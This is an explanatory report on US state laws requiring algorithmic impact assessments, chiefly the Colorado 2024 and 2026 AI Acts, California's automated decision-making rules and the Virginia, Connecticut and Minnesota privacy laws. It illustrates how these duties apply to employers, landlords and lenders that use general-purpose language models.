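# State algorithmic impact assessment laws and companies that deploy general-purpose AI models

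## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and who has to make one

An algorithmic impact assessment is a written study of what an automated system is for, whom it may harm, and what the organization using it has done about the harm. The organization writes it before using the system and revises it afterwards. As of December 2026, the duty to write one in the United States comes mainly from privacy law. Colorado passed the first broad mandate for AI systems in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require an assessment, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). California's privacy rules, which do require one, took effect on 1 January 2026, with some requirements arriving later, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's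 New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. Other privacy laws, including Colorado's, require assessments of some profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

Legislators mostly wrote these duties with single-purpose tools in mind, such as a program that predicts loan defaults. Many companies now build their tools on general-purpose models instead. These AI models, also called foundation models, can do many tasks, and others adapt them to particular uses. Large language models are one example. The company responsible for the decision then depends on a model it did not make and cannot inspect.

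### Where the idea came from

Other fields used impact assessments before they were proposed for automated systems. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and report the results in an environmental impact statement. Privacy, data protection and human rights specialists use similar studies. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed impact assessments for the automated systems that public agencies were adopting in policing, criminal justice and schools.

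*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an agency complete an assessment before committing to an automated decision system. The agency would publish its definition of such a system, disclose each system's purpose and reach, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities it affected, and plan how outside researchers would get access once it was running. The public could then comment and challenge an inadequate assessment. The process would cover donated systems as well as purchased ones. For example, Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the system less visible to the city council.

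AI Now's proposal differed from the EU's data protection impact assessment mainly in the role it gave to outsiders. The General Data Protection Regulation already required companies as well as public bodies to make these assessments, but Reisman and colleagues pointed out that the process involved no public disclosure and no built-in review by outside researchers.

American legislators ended up closer to the European pattern. A 2019 bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have required companies with large user bases to make assessments, as *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* recounts, but Congress did not pass it. Colorado then wrote its own version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), or the 2024 Act. The company using the system would have completed the assessment itself or hired a contractor to do so, and kept it for at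 least three years after last using the system. The subsection on assessments did not require publication, a comment period or access for researchers. Such an assessment is a company's account of its own conduct, and its value as evidence depends heavily on the testing behind it.

Canada has required its own federal agencies to complete an assessment since April 2019, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police is among those that have done so. The assessment is a scored questionnaire. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. The risk score, as a share of the maximum, places the system in one of four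 impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, or high impact. With the deduction, it has 76.5 points and scores 45%, which is Level II.

The department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes live. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires the department to publish the final results, which the 2024 Act never required of companies.

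One of the tool's instructions is awkward for anyone who buys AI from elsewhere. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer if the question is about risk.

### How it differs from an audit, a model evaluation and a notice

An auditor checks whether an organization has met a set standard, and is often independent of that organization. An organization usually does its own impact assessment, which involves judging harms for which there may be no pass mark. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* lists cybersecurity audits and risk assessments (California's name for impact assessments) as separate requirements.

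A model evaluation is narrower than an impact assessment. It measures how a model performs on a set of tests, such as whether the score it gives a résumé changes when the name does. An evaluator can run such a test without knowing which company will use the model, or on whom. The results are inputs to an impact assessment, and the 2024 Act treated them that way. It would have required firms supplying a system for important decisions to describe how they evaluated it, and to give customers the information they needed for an assessment through documents such as model cards, which summarize a model's training, testing and limits.

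A consumer notice tells the person affected by a decision that an automated system plays a part in it. A company can post one without having studied the system's effects. In 2026, Colorado's legislature kept the requirement for notices but dropped the one for assessments. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (the 2026 Act), a prominent public notice close to the point of interaction will satisfy the duty to inform people beforehand. The company must give a fuller explanation only after a decision goes against someone.

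### The supply chain, and an example

Three companies are commonly involved when a general-purpose model affects a person. The first trains the model and sells access to it, the second builds a software product on it, and the third buys that product and uses it on people.

An employer that hires in both California and Colorado receives 1,000 applications for a job. Its annual revenue is well above $28 million, roughly the threshold for California's privacy law. It licenses hiring software from a vendor that has not trained its own model. For each application, the software sends the résumé, the employer's job description and the vendor's instructions to a large language model run by another company. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and a few lines of reasons. The software ranks the applicants, and a recruiter reads only about the top fifty applications. The company that makes the model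 also sells it for coding, translation and many other uses, and does not know that this vendor uses it for hiring.

State AI laws classify such companies by role. A developer makes, sells or substantially changes an AI system. A deployer uses one to make or influence consequential decisions, which are decisions about a person's access to, or the terms of, things such as a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care or education. California calls these "significant decisions". In the example, the employer is the deployer and the vendor is a developer. The model maker is harder to classify, and Colorado's two laws treat it differently.

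In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly defined a developer as anyone doing business in the state who "develops or intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system. Read literally, that includes the model maker. But the main developer duties applied only to high-risk AI systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making it "when deployed". A general-purpose model could thus become high-risk because of how a customer's customer used it. The vendor more clearly counted as a developer, because a substantial modification meant any deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Such discrimination is unlawful different treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from use of the system. Instructions that turn a text model into a ranking tool for job applicants are arguably a substantial modification.

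Two years later, the Colorado General Assembly addressed model makers in the definition of developer. The maker of a component is a developer if it designed, marketed, configured or contracted the component for use in a covered decision tool, but not if someone else builds the component into such a tool without the maker's actual knowledge. The 2026 Act therefore does not cover the model maker in the example. It probably would if the model maker advertised the model for screening applicants and knew that the vendor was using it for that purpose. An employer that dropped the vendor and wrote its own instructions for the model would still be only a deployer, because the definition of developer excludes companies that build a tool for internal use.

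### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

The first difficulty is identifying the system's purpose. The 2024 Act required a developer to use reasonable care to protect against risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", and it required the deployer's assessment to state the system's purpose and intended use cases. These requirements work for a system built for one task, such as predicting loan defaults. But the maker of a large language model intends more or less every use that its terms do not forbid. The model gets a definite purpose only when the vendor writes instructions for it, so the employer can easily describe what the ranking tool is for but may find nothing about hiring in the model maker's documents.

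The employer may know little about the model's training data because it is two contracts away from the company that chose the data, and the vendor may know little more. Both Colorado laws made allowances for this. The 2024 Act required developers to provide only high-level summaries of the types of data, let them withhold trade secrets, and limited the deployer's assessment to what was reasonably known or available to it. The 2026 Act requires developers to describe categories of training data only "to the extent known". Hardly anyone could comply without such allowances, but they also let a vendor report that it does not know what went into the model, and let the employer record that answer without either of them finding out.

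The model maker also cannot foresee what every customer will do, so legislators have based exemptions on how a company sells and configures a system. The 2026 Act exempts technology that converses with consumers if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and if a use policy forbids that use. The law firm ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to qualify for this exemption. The Act also exempts a tool that an individual uses solely to summarize or organize information for human review, so a recruiter could have the model condense 1,000 résumés without bringing it under the Act. If the recruiter also asks for a score and relies on it, the exemption no longer applies, because the Act lists scoring and ranking among the ways of materially influencing a decision.

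The model may also change after the vendor has tested its product. The 2026 Act requires a developer to notify deployers of material updates, and it defines updates to include changes to a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. But a model maker that is not a "developer" has no such duty. It could replace the model behind the ranking tool, and the vendor would have to rely on its contract or its own repeated tests to find out.

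There is still a good case for requiring the employer to do the assessment. Discrimination in hiring shows up in who gets interviews, and the employer has those records while the model maker does not. The employer can compare selection rates between groups without seeing any training data, but it cannot easily explain a disparity it finds or correct one that comes from the model itself.

### Who carries the duty in the example

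In Colorado, probably nobody has to make an algorithmic impact assessment for hiring. The 2024 Act would have required one from the employer, but the 2026 Act does not. Goodwin notes that other laws, such as the Colorado Privacy Act, may still require one. However, the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the Privacy Act largely excludes employees and job applicants.

California's rules cover hiring. How they apply to the ranking software depends largely on whether it counts as automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the term in both states for technology that processes personal data to make or support decisions about people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' definitions. Colorado requires only that the output help guide a decision and have more than a trivial effect on the outcome. In California the technology must substantially replace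 human decision-making, and a human counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. The recruiter in the example never opened about 950 of the applications, so the employer would struggle to show human involvement in those rejections.

The vendor could need its own California assessment. Faegre Drinker (2025) lists processing personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions among the activities that require one. This vendor hasn't trained anything, but it would need an assessment if it began to tune the model on past applications and was itself large enough for the privacy law to apply.

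Separate laws cover the makers of the most powerful models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act of July 2026. The Illinois act is the first to add a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It concerns "catastrophic risks" (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) and places most of its obligations on developers with revenue above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Neither the employer nor the vendor in the example has such duties.

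The distinction between developers and deployers could matter more if Congress passes H.R. 9925, a pending House bill. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting but preserve state rules for deployers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An employer's duty to make an assessment seems likely to survive under that wording, but a vendor's is less certain to, because a court could treat a firm that adapts someone else's model as a developer.

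## Privacy laws that require assessments of profiling, 2021 to 2026

States began requiring companies to assess automated judgments about people before any state passed a broad AI law. Virginia did so in 2021, in a general privacy statute. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) described Virginia's requirement as the first for American businesses that resembled the EU's data protection impact assessment. Colorado, Connecticut and Minnesota later imposed similar requirements. These laws did not depend on the 2024 Act and remained in force after its repeal.

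### The model that began in Virginia

The privacy laws place the duty to assess profiling on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that handles the data on the controller's instructions is a processor. A landlord that screens tenants with a vendor's software is normally the controller, and the vendor is its processor.

The Code of Virginia's *Data protection assessments* section requires a controller to assess profiling that presents a reasonably foreseeable risk to consumers of unfair or deceptive treatment; unlawful disparate impact; financial, physical or reputational injury; an offensive intrusion into private affairs; or other substantial injury. Disparate impact means that a practice has worse results for one group, even if the company applies it to everyone alike. Targeted advertising, sales of personal data and the use of sensitive data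 require an assessment regardless of the risk.

The landlord has the same duty whether its scores come from a simple points table or a large language model. But the landlord is the first to judge whether a harm is foreseeable, and if it sees none, it may write no assessment.

In the assessment, the controller weighs the benefits of the processing to itself, the consumer and the public against the risks that remain after safeguards, taking into account what consumers reasonably expect. Virginia does not require the controller to test accuracy or compare groups, and the section sets no interval for reviewing the assessment. A company could probably comply by writing a few pages of argument, without measuring anything.

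### What Colorado's privacy rules require

Colorado's attorney general issued rules that were far more specific than Virginia's law about what a company must write in an assessment. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rulemaking* records public input from March 2022 and a final hearing in February 2023, and the rules took effect that July. Virginia's assessment duty had already started in January 2023, although the law blog Regulatory Oversight called Colorado the first state to regulate profiling and assessments under a general privacy law.

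*Colorado Privacy Act Regulations*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's copy of the rules, describes the assessment as a "genuine, thoughtful analysis". The assessment must demonstrate that the benefits outweigh the risks once safeguards are in place, whereas Virginia requires only that the company weigh the two. A Colorado company that finds that the risks outweigh the benefits cannot complete a valid assessment, so it must add safeguards or abandon the plan.

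Every assessment must cover the data, the company's relationship with the people concerned, the purposes, the risks and the safeguards. It must also name the people who contributed and carry the signatures of those who approved it. For profiling, the rules add twelve items, as applicable to the risk in question:

- the specific types of personal data
- the decision the company will make
- the benefits of automated over manual processing
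- why the profiling relates directly and reasonably to the company's goods and services
- the training data and logic used to create the system, including any statistics used in the analysis
- for software bought from a third party, its name and copies of evaluations sufficient to show its accuracy and reliability
- the system's outputs
- how the company uses those outputs, and whether they decide or substantially contribute to decisions on matters such as housing, lending or health care
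- the degree and details of any human involvement
- how the company evaluates the system for fairness and disparate impact, and the results
- safeguards against the harms it has identified
- safeguards for any data sets that the profiling produces

The item on training data is hard to satisfy with a general-purpose model. The rules let the third party that created the system provide the explanation, but unlike Colorado's two AI laws, they have no exception for facts the company cannot find out. They also do not settle whether "the Profiling system" means only the vendor's ranking product or includes the underlying model. If it means only the product, the landlord can describe the instructions, the inputs and any data the vendor used for tuning. If it includes the model, the landlord must also account for the model maker's training data. The few lines of reasons that the model returns with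 each score cannot replace this explanation, since they are part of the model's output and may not reflect how it reached the score.

The landlord needs evaluations of the finished product, either the vendor's or its own. A model maker may publish many test results, but good scores on coding or mathematics are weak evidence that the model ranks tenants accurately.

If profiling supports a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the rules require the company to update its assessment at least once a year and include a new evaluation for fairness and disparate impact, with the results. The company may choose the evaluation method. It must also disclose in its privacy notice whether it has evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, and with what outcome, although trade secrets remain protected.

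The rules require an assessment whether the processing is solely automated, human-reviewed or human-involved. However, a company may refuse a consumer's request to opt out of human-involved profiling if it explains the human's role in the processing and gives certain other information. A landlord whose agents seriously consider every application may therefore keep using the score after a tenant objects, but must still assess it.

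A company must finish the assessment before profiling begins. If it later changes the processing in a way that materially alters the risk, the rules treat the result as a new activity, and the assessment must reflect the change. Their examples include changes to the algorithm, software or processor. So if the vendor moved to a new language model in March, the landlord could not safely wait until its yearly review in December to update the assessment. The rules apply to activities created after 1 July 2023, but the same provision could also cover an older system after a major change.

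The company must keep each version of the assessment for as long as the activity continues and for at least three years afterwards. If the attorney general requests an assessment, the company has 30 days to provide it.

### Why the 2026 repeal did not end these duties

The Colorado Privacy Act is in part 13 of the state's consumer protection law, and the 2024 Act was in part 17. The 2026 Act (Colorado General Assembly, *An Act Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, 2026) rewrites part 17. It relies on the Privacy Act as current law, using that law's definition of "personal data" and its procedure for correcting inaccurate records.

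The attorney general's office treats the Privacy Act the same way. Its August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), takes a definition from the Privacy Act and warns that complying with the 2026 Act does not ensure compliance with other statutes.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the Colorado legislature did not explain how the new law fits with the privacy rules on profiling when a company is subject to both. The safest reading is that both apply in full. Under that reading, a large landlord using a ranking tool in Colorado would have to give the 2026 Act's notices from January 2027 and keep writing the Privacy Act's assessments.

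### Connecticut's impact assessments and Minnesota's wider trigger

Connecticut already required data protection assessments on the Virginia pattern, and in 2025 it added a second duty, the "impact assessment". The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025), or SB 1295, requires one from any controller that uses profiling to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer, whether or not the controller foresees a harm. The duty covers activities created or generated on or after 1 August 2026 and is not retroactive, so a tool in use before then is exempt at least until the company starts a new activity.

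The assessment has seven parts:

- the purpose, intended use cases, deployment context and benefits of the profiling
- any known or reasonably foreseeable heightened risk of harm, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the main categories of personal data that go in, and the outputs
- the main categories of personal data used to customize the profiling, if any
- the metrics used to evaluate performance and known limitations
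- measures to tell consumers about the profiling
- monitoring after deployment and safeguards for users

The list in Connecticut's privacy law closely follows the one in Colorado's 2024 Act, but replaces algorithmic discrimination with harm to consumers. Connecticut therefore requires much of the same content as Colorado's repealed assessment.

Connecticut's assessment requirements suit a general-purpose model better than Colorado's privacy rules do. They cover data used for customization but have no item for the data used to train the original model, and they limit the whole assessment to what the controller reasonably knows or can obtain. However, they require less proof. A company must report any metrics it used, but the list does not expressly require it to test for disparate impact, and the section does not require a yearly review.

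Connecticut requires a processor to give the controller the information the controller needs for both kinds of assessment. The processor must also bind its subcontractors, by written contract, to its own obligations "with respect to the personal data". If the vendor sends applications to a model maker that handles them only on instructions, the model maker is probably such a subcontractor. It is less clear whether that entitles the landlord to the model maker's bias tests, because those tests concern the model and may not have involved any of the landlord's data.

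SB 1295 also allows a company to process personal data to detect or correct bias in its profiling if it cannot do so effectively without that data, applies safeguards, gives no third party access and deletes the data afterwards. A processor does not count as a third party under the act, so a vendor could apparently test for bias on the landlord's behalf.

Minnesota's assessment duty took effect on 31 July 2025. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Data Privacy Policies; Data Privacy and Protection Assessments*, the assessment weighs benefits against risks much as Virginia's does, and must include the company's privacy policies and procedures. Minnesota's trigger omits the word "unlawful" from the phrase "unlawful disparate impact", which Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut use, so a company cannot skip Minnesota's assessment by arguing that it has a lawful business reason for a foreseeable disparity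 between groups.

According to the privacy law blog Byte Back, Minnesota's bill also created a novel right to question the result of a profiling decision. Connecticut has since adopted a version of that right, which lets consumers correct wrong data and have the company reconsider if the decision is about housing.

| State and document | What triggers it | Main content | Timing | Attorney general's access |
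|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia: data protection assessment | Profiling with a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact or other stated harm | Benefits weighed against remaining risks | Activities created after 1 January 2023 | By civil investigative demand, if relevant to an investigation |
| Colorado: data protection assessment | Profiling with a similar list of foreseeable risks | General contents plus twelve items on profiling | Before use, then at least yearly for significant decisions; activities created after 1 July 2023 | Within 30 days of a request |
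| Connecticut: data protection assessment | As in Virginia | Benefits weighed against remaining risks | Activities created after 1 July 2023 | If relevant to an investigation |
| Connecticut: impact assessment | Any profiling used to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Seven items, as far as reasonably known or available | Activities created on or after 1 August 2026 | If relevant to an investigation |
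| Minnesota: data privacy and protection assessment | As in Virginia, but the disparate impact need not be unlawful | Benefits weighed against remaining risks, plus privacy policies | In force since 31 July 2025 | By civil investigative demand, if relevant to an investigation |

None of the four states requires a company to publish its assessment. Virginia and Connecticut exempt assessments from their freedom of information laws, and Minnesota classifies them as nonpublic. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how well companies carry out their assessments.

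Each state accepts an assessment written for another law, including another state's, if its scope and effect are similar enough, and Colorado lets a company add a supplement for anything missing. The 2024 Act would have had a similar rule. A company active in several states could start with Colorado's twelve items and add Connecticut's items on monitoring and customization.

### Job applicants, banks and health bodies

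Most of these laws exclude workers and job applicants. Connecticut exempts data about job applicants, employees and contractors to the extent that a company collects and uses it in the context of that role. The Minnesota Legislature's *Scope; Exclusions* has a similar exemption, limited to data used "solely" in that context. Colorado's exclusion comes from its definition of "consumer", which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as residents acting in a personal or household capacity. The 2026 Act had to add employees and job applicants to that definition to cover them. California's privacy rules do cover workers.

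Colorado's privacy rules nevertheless list "employment opportunities" among the decisions that profiling may affect. The phrase could still apply to a job site that profiles its users to decide which vacancies they see, because those users may not have applied for anything. But it does not bring an employer's ordinary applicants back within the law's scope.

Financial companies can be exempt as institutions or only for certain data. Minnesota exempts banks and credit unions, along with affiliates engaged principally in financial activities. It also exempts data that companies handle in compliance with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on the privacy of customers' financial information. Connecticut used to exempt every financial institution under that act. Since July 2026 it has exempted only certain types, including regulated banks that meet several conditions, but it still exempts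 the data.

Connecticut exempts hospitals, insurers and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, while Minnesota mainly exempts the health information itself. A Minnesota hospital might therefore have to conduct an assessment for profiling that uses other data.

### The same model used by an employer, a landlord and a lender

The employer in the hiring example would not have to do an assessment for its ranking under the privacy laws of Colorado, Connecticut or Minnesota. The vendor is in a similar position while it only processes applications for the employer. If it starts using the applications to improve a product for other customers, it is arguably deciding the purpose of the processing itself, which would make it a controller in Connecticut. The vendor would also find it harder to argue that it was using the data only in the context of someone's job application.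 It might then have to do its own assessment.

The exemption does not cover landlords. Suppose a property company uses the same model to score rental applications from 0 to 100, and its agents read only the highest-scoring ones. The applicants are consumers, and the scoring is profiling. The model could foreseeably give lower scores to applicants from a protected group, for example by penalizing gaps in rental history. If the company is large enough to fall under Colorado's Privacy Act, it must complete an assessment before using the tool and repeat the fairness evaluation every year.

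In Connecticut, even a small landlord may have to do an assessment. SB 1295 lowered the general threshold from 100,000 consumers to 35,000, and it also covers any company that processes sensitive data, unless it does so solely to complete a payment. Sensitive data now includes Social Security numbers. As worded, the law covers a landlord with forty apartments that asks applicants for those numbers. The landlord can leave out activity that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates and authorizes, such as using a credit report, but probably not a language model's scoring of the landlord's own application forms. In Minnesota, the same landlord would almost certainly be exempt, because the law generally excludes small businesses and otherwise has a threshold of 100,000 consumers, or 25,000 for companies that earn over a quarter of their revenue from selling personal data.

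A lender could use the model in the same way and have to assess much less. A bank would probably be exempt in both Connecticut and Minnesota. Either state's law may cover an online lender that is not a bank, but most of the data in its loan applications would be exempt because it falls under the federal financial privacy law. The lender could have to assess how it targets advertisements at website visitors but not how it decides which applicants to refuse.

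## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and what its impact assessment had to contain

Colorado's 2024 Act would have covered the job applicants whom the state's privacy law excludes. It defined a consumer as any individual living in Colorado, with no exception for workers or applicants, and it set no minimum revenue or number of customers. It did not exclude nonprofits and appeared to cover state and local governments, according to the National Law Review. The Act never applied to anyone, because the legislature postponed its original start date of 1 February 2026 and then passed the 2026 Act. Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026) reported that the new law would "largely scrap" the earlier framework.

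### Which systems were high-risk

Under the Act, a decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. Byte Back (2024) reported that legislators had removed criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services from the original list.

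The company then had to consider what the AI system contributed to the decision. The system's output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The Act also counted any content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone used as a basis for the decision. The output did not have to be decisive, so a score that a recruiter overruled nine times out of ten could still count because it could change the result in the tenth case.

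A system was high-risk if, when deployed, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The Act excluded certain tools for detecting patterns in past decisions and systems intended only for a "narrow procedural task", a phrase it did not define. Converting résumés into a single format probably qualified as such a task, but scoring them almost certainly did not.

The bill that the Colorado General Assembly first considered in April 2024 had a narrower test, covering only systems that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, for consequential decisions. AI output counted only if it was a "key factor" in a person's decision. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in testimony filed alongside that of the software trade group BSA (2024). It argued that companies could opt out of such a law at will, because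 a vendor could print a disclaimer that its tool was not designed to be a main factor in any decision, and an employer could have someone approve the results without scrutiny. Applicants might never learn of the tool, so they could not dispute the company's claim. The group cited a study of New York City's AI hiring law, which is limited to tools that dominate a decision. The study found that few companies were carrying out the required audits or making the required disclosures. This is consistent with companies exempting themselves, but some may have ignored the law.

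The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024) rewrote the bill and introduced the broader test that became law. It also dropped an exclusion for systems that perform a task "preparatory" to an assessment of a person. Under that exclusion, a hiring vendor could have argued that ranking 1,000 applicants only prepares them for a recruiter to read.

Under the final test, the ranking software in the hiring example was high-risk. Choosing whom to interview affects an employment opportunity, and the score can alter the outcome because the recruiter never opens the application ranked 400th. The software would still have been high-risk if the recruiter had read every application and used the scores only to break ties. It might also have been high-risk if it had produced written summaries instead of scores, since a summary is content about a consumer and the recruiter would be relying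 on it.

The Act exempted some insurers and banks from the assessment by treating them as fully compliant with the Act. An insurer qualified if it was subject to a specified section of Colorado's insurance law. A bank qualified if regulators examined it under published guidance on high-risk AI that was at least as strict as the Act and required regular audits for discrimination. Any company that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

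### The exclusion for chatbots

The Act also excluded technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give them information, make referrals or recommendations, and answer questions, provided it was subject to an accepted use policy that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

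If the employer puts a chatbot on its careers page to answer questions about shifts and benefits, the exclusion applies. The chatbot becomes high-risk if the employer then has it ask applicants about their experience and forward only those whose answers it rates highly, even though the model and the use policy have not changed. To qualify for the exclusion, the policy only had to forbid certain content, whereas the 2026 Act's exemption requires a policy that forbids use in consequential decisions.

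The exclusion achieved very little, because a chatbot that was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision was not high-risk anyway. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) acknowledged that critics might find the whole list of excluded technologies, which also included calculators and spreadsheets, redundant. They thought that the sponsor had probably included the list for clarity and to win support, and that the condition about a use policy might encourage ethical conduct without direct regulation. But the incentive was weak, because a company without a policy lost nothing unless its chatbot was influencing decisions, and in that case a policy would not have helped.

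Even a company whose chatbot was not high-risk had to tell consumers that they were interacting with an AI system, unless that was obvious.

### The seven parts of the assessment

A deployer of a high-risk system had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment. If the deployer met all the Act's requirements for deployers, a court would have presumed that it used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Companies that found and fixed their own violations could raise a separate affirmative defense.

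The assessment had seven required parts, but the deployer had to provide them only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to the deployer". The bill as introduced had no such limit. No court ever had to interpret the phrase. On the most natural reading, it excused the deployer from providing facts it could not get with reasonable effort, such as details of the model's training that the model maker kept secret. It probably did not excuse a deployer that never asked its vendor, because an answer the vendor would have given was reasonably available.

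For the employer in the hiring example, the seven parts would have worked as follows:

1. *The system's purpose, intended use cases, deployment context and benefits.* The employer knew why it was ranking applicants and what it hoped to gain. It needed the vendor to say which uses the product was designed for, but it needed nothing from the model maker. The limit excused almost nothing here.

2. *Any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, their nature, and the steps taken to reduce them.* The employer knew its jobs and could study who reached the top fifty. It needed the vendor's test results and, through the vendor, whatever the model maker had learned about how the model treats different groups. The limit excused the employer from reporting a hidden bias that neither company had disclosed. It was a weaker excuse if the employer could have found the bias by changing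 the names on a few hundred résumés and scoring them again.

3. *The categories of data that the system processes as inputs, and its outputs.* The employer could see résumés and job descriptions going in and scores and reasons coming out. It had to ask the vendor whether the software added anything else, such as information from the web. If the vendor refused to say, the limit probably protected the employer. This part covered only data that the system processed in use. None of the seven parts asked the employer to describe the data used to train the original model.

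4. *The categories of data that the deployer used to customize the system, if any.* An employer might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as five years of its own hiring decisions. It would then have listed the résumés and the outcomes. It needed nothing from the model maker, and the limit offered no real excuse because the employer had chosen the data. The Act did not define "customize", so the word may also have covered sample résumés placed in the model's instructions. It did not cover data that the vendor had used on its own account.

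5. *Any metrics used to evaluate the system's performance and known limitations.* The employer could report its own measurements, such as how often the recruiter agreed with the ranking. It needed the vendor's results for the finished product, including whether the same résumé received the same score twice. The model maker's results on general tests were of less use. The limit excused the employer from reporting results that the vendor withheld, but the word "any" excused more, because an employer that had measured nothing had no metrics to report.

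6. *Transparency measures, including any steps to tell consumers that the system is in use.* This part concerned the employer's own conduct, so the limit excused nothing. Other provisions required it to notify applicants before the decision and to give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a chance to appeal. To explain how the system had contributed to a rejection, it would have needed help from the vendor.

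7. *Monitoring after deployment and safeguards for users, including how the deployer oversees the system and deals with problems.* The employer knew who checked the rankings and who handled complaints. It needed the vendor to tell it when the underlying model changed, because checks designed for one model can miss the faults of the next. The limit excused ignorance of a change that nobody had announced.

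The Act let each deployer choose its own method of testing for bias rather than prescribing one. Rice and colleagues contrasted it with New York City's law, which requires specific auditing practices and has drawn criticism for using undeveloped or inappropriate measures. Civil society groups objected that Colorado's approach gave companies too much freedom to declare their own systems fair.

The deployer also had to review each system at least once a year to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination, and this separate duty did more to encourage measurement. The employer probably could not have done this without comparing the results for different groups of applicants. The Act also removed one reason not to test by stating that using a system solely to check it for discrimination did not count as algorithmic discrimination.

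### Timing, records and shared assessments

The deployer had to complete an assessment when it deployed a high-risk system, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. If the vendor released on 1 March a version built on a new model, the employer could have used it until 30 May without a finished assessment. Colorado's privacy rules are stricter because they require a company to finish its assessment before profiling begins.

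In an assessment that followed a modification, the deployer also had to disclose how far its use of the system had matched or departed from the uses the developer intended.

An update restarted the 90 days only if it was a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change that created a new, foreseeable risk. Switching to a new language model is deliberate, and the new model might treat groups of applicants differently. If the vendor had not tested it, the vendor would have struggled to argue that it could foresee no new risk. The Act made an exception for changes that a system makes by learning during use, if the deployer had planned for them in its first assessment and the technical documentation described them. That exception did not cover replacing one finished model with another.

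The deployer had to keep the assessment, earlier versions of it and the related records for at least three years. The attorney general could demand all of these on 90 days' notice. The state's open records law did not apply to them, so an applicant could not have used it to get the assessment from the attorney general.

Two provisions reduced the need for repeated assessments. One assessment could cover a comparable set of systems, so the employer could probably have written a single one for its warehouse and office ranking tools if they used the same model and similar instructions. The case for combining them would have been weaker if one tool screened job applicants and the other set pay. Like the privacy laws, the Act also accepted a sufficiently similar assessment written for another law. A landlord with an assessment under Colorado's privacy rules would have had most of what it needed,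 but the employer would have had no such assessment to reuse for its applicants.

### The exemption for small deployers

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time equivalent employees could skip the assessment, the risk management program and the public statement about its AI systems. It still had to use reasonable care, notify consumers and offer appeals. To keep the exemption, it had to meet these conditions for as long as it used the system:

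- it did not train the system on its own data
- it used the system for the intended uses that the developer had disclosed to it
- the system continued learning from data other than the deployer's own
- it gave consumers any impact assessment that the developer had completed and passed on, if that assessment contained substantially similar information

A firm with thirty employees that bought the ranking software and left it unchanged would probably have qualified for the exemption. Its claim would have been weaker if it had pasted résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, because the model maker might not have disclosed hiring as an intended use. The firm would also have lost the exemption if it had fine-tuned a model on its past hiring decisions.

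The condition on learning was badly drafted. Read literally, it excluded any system that had stopped learning, including many released language models. Legislators more likely meant that any further learning had to rely on other people's data.

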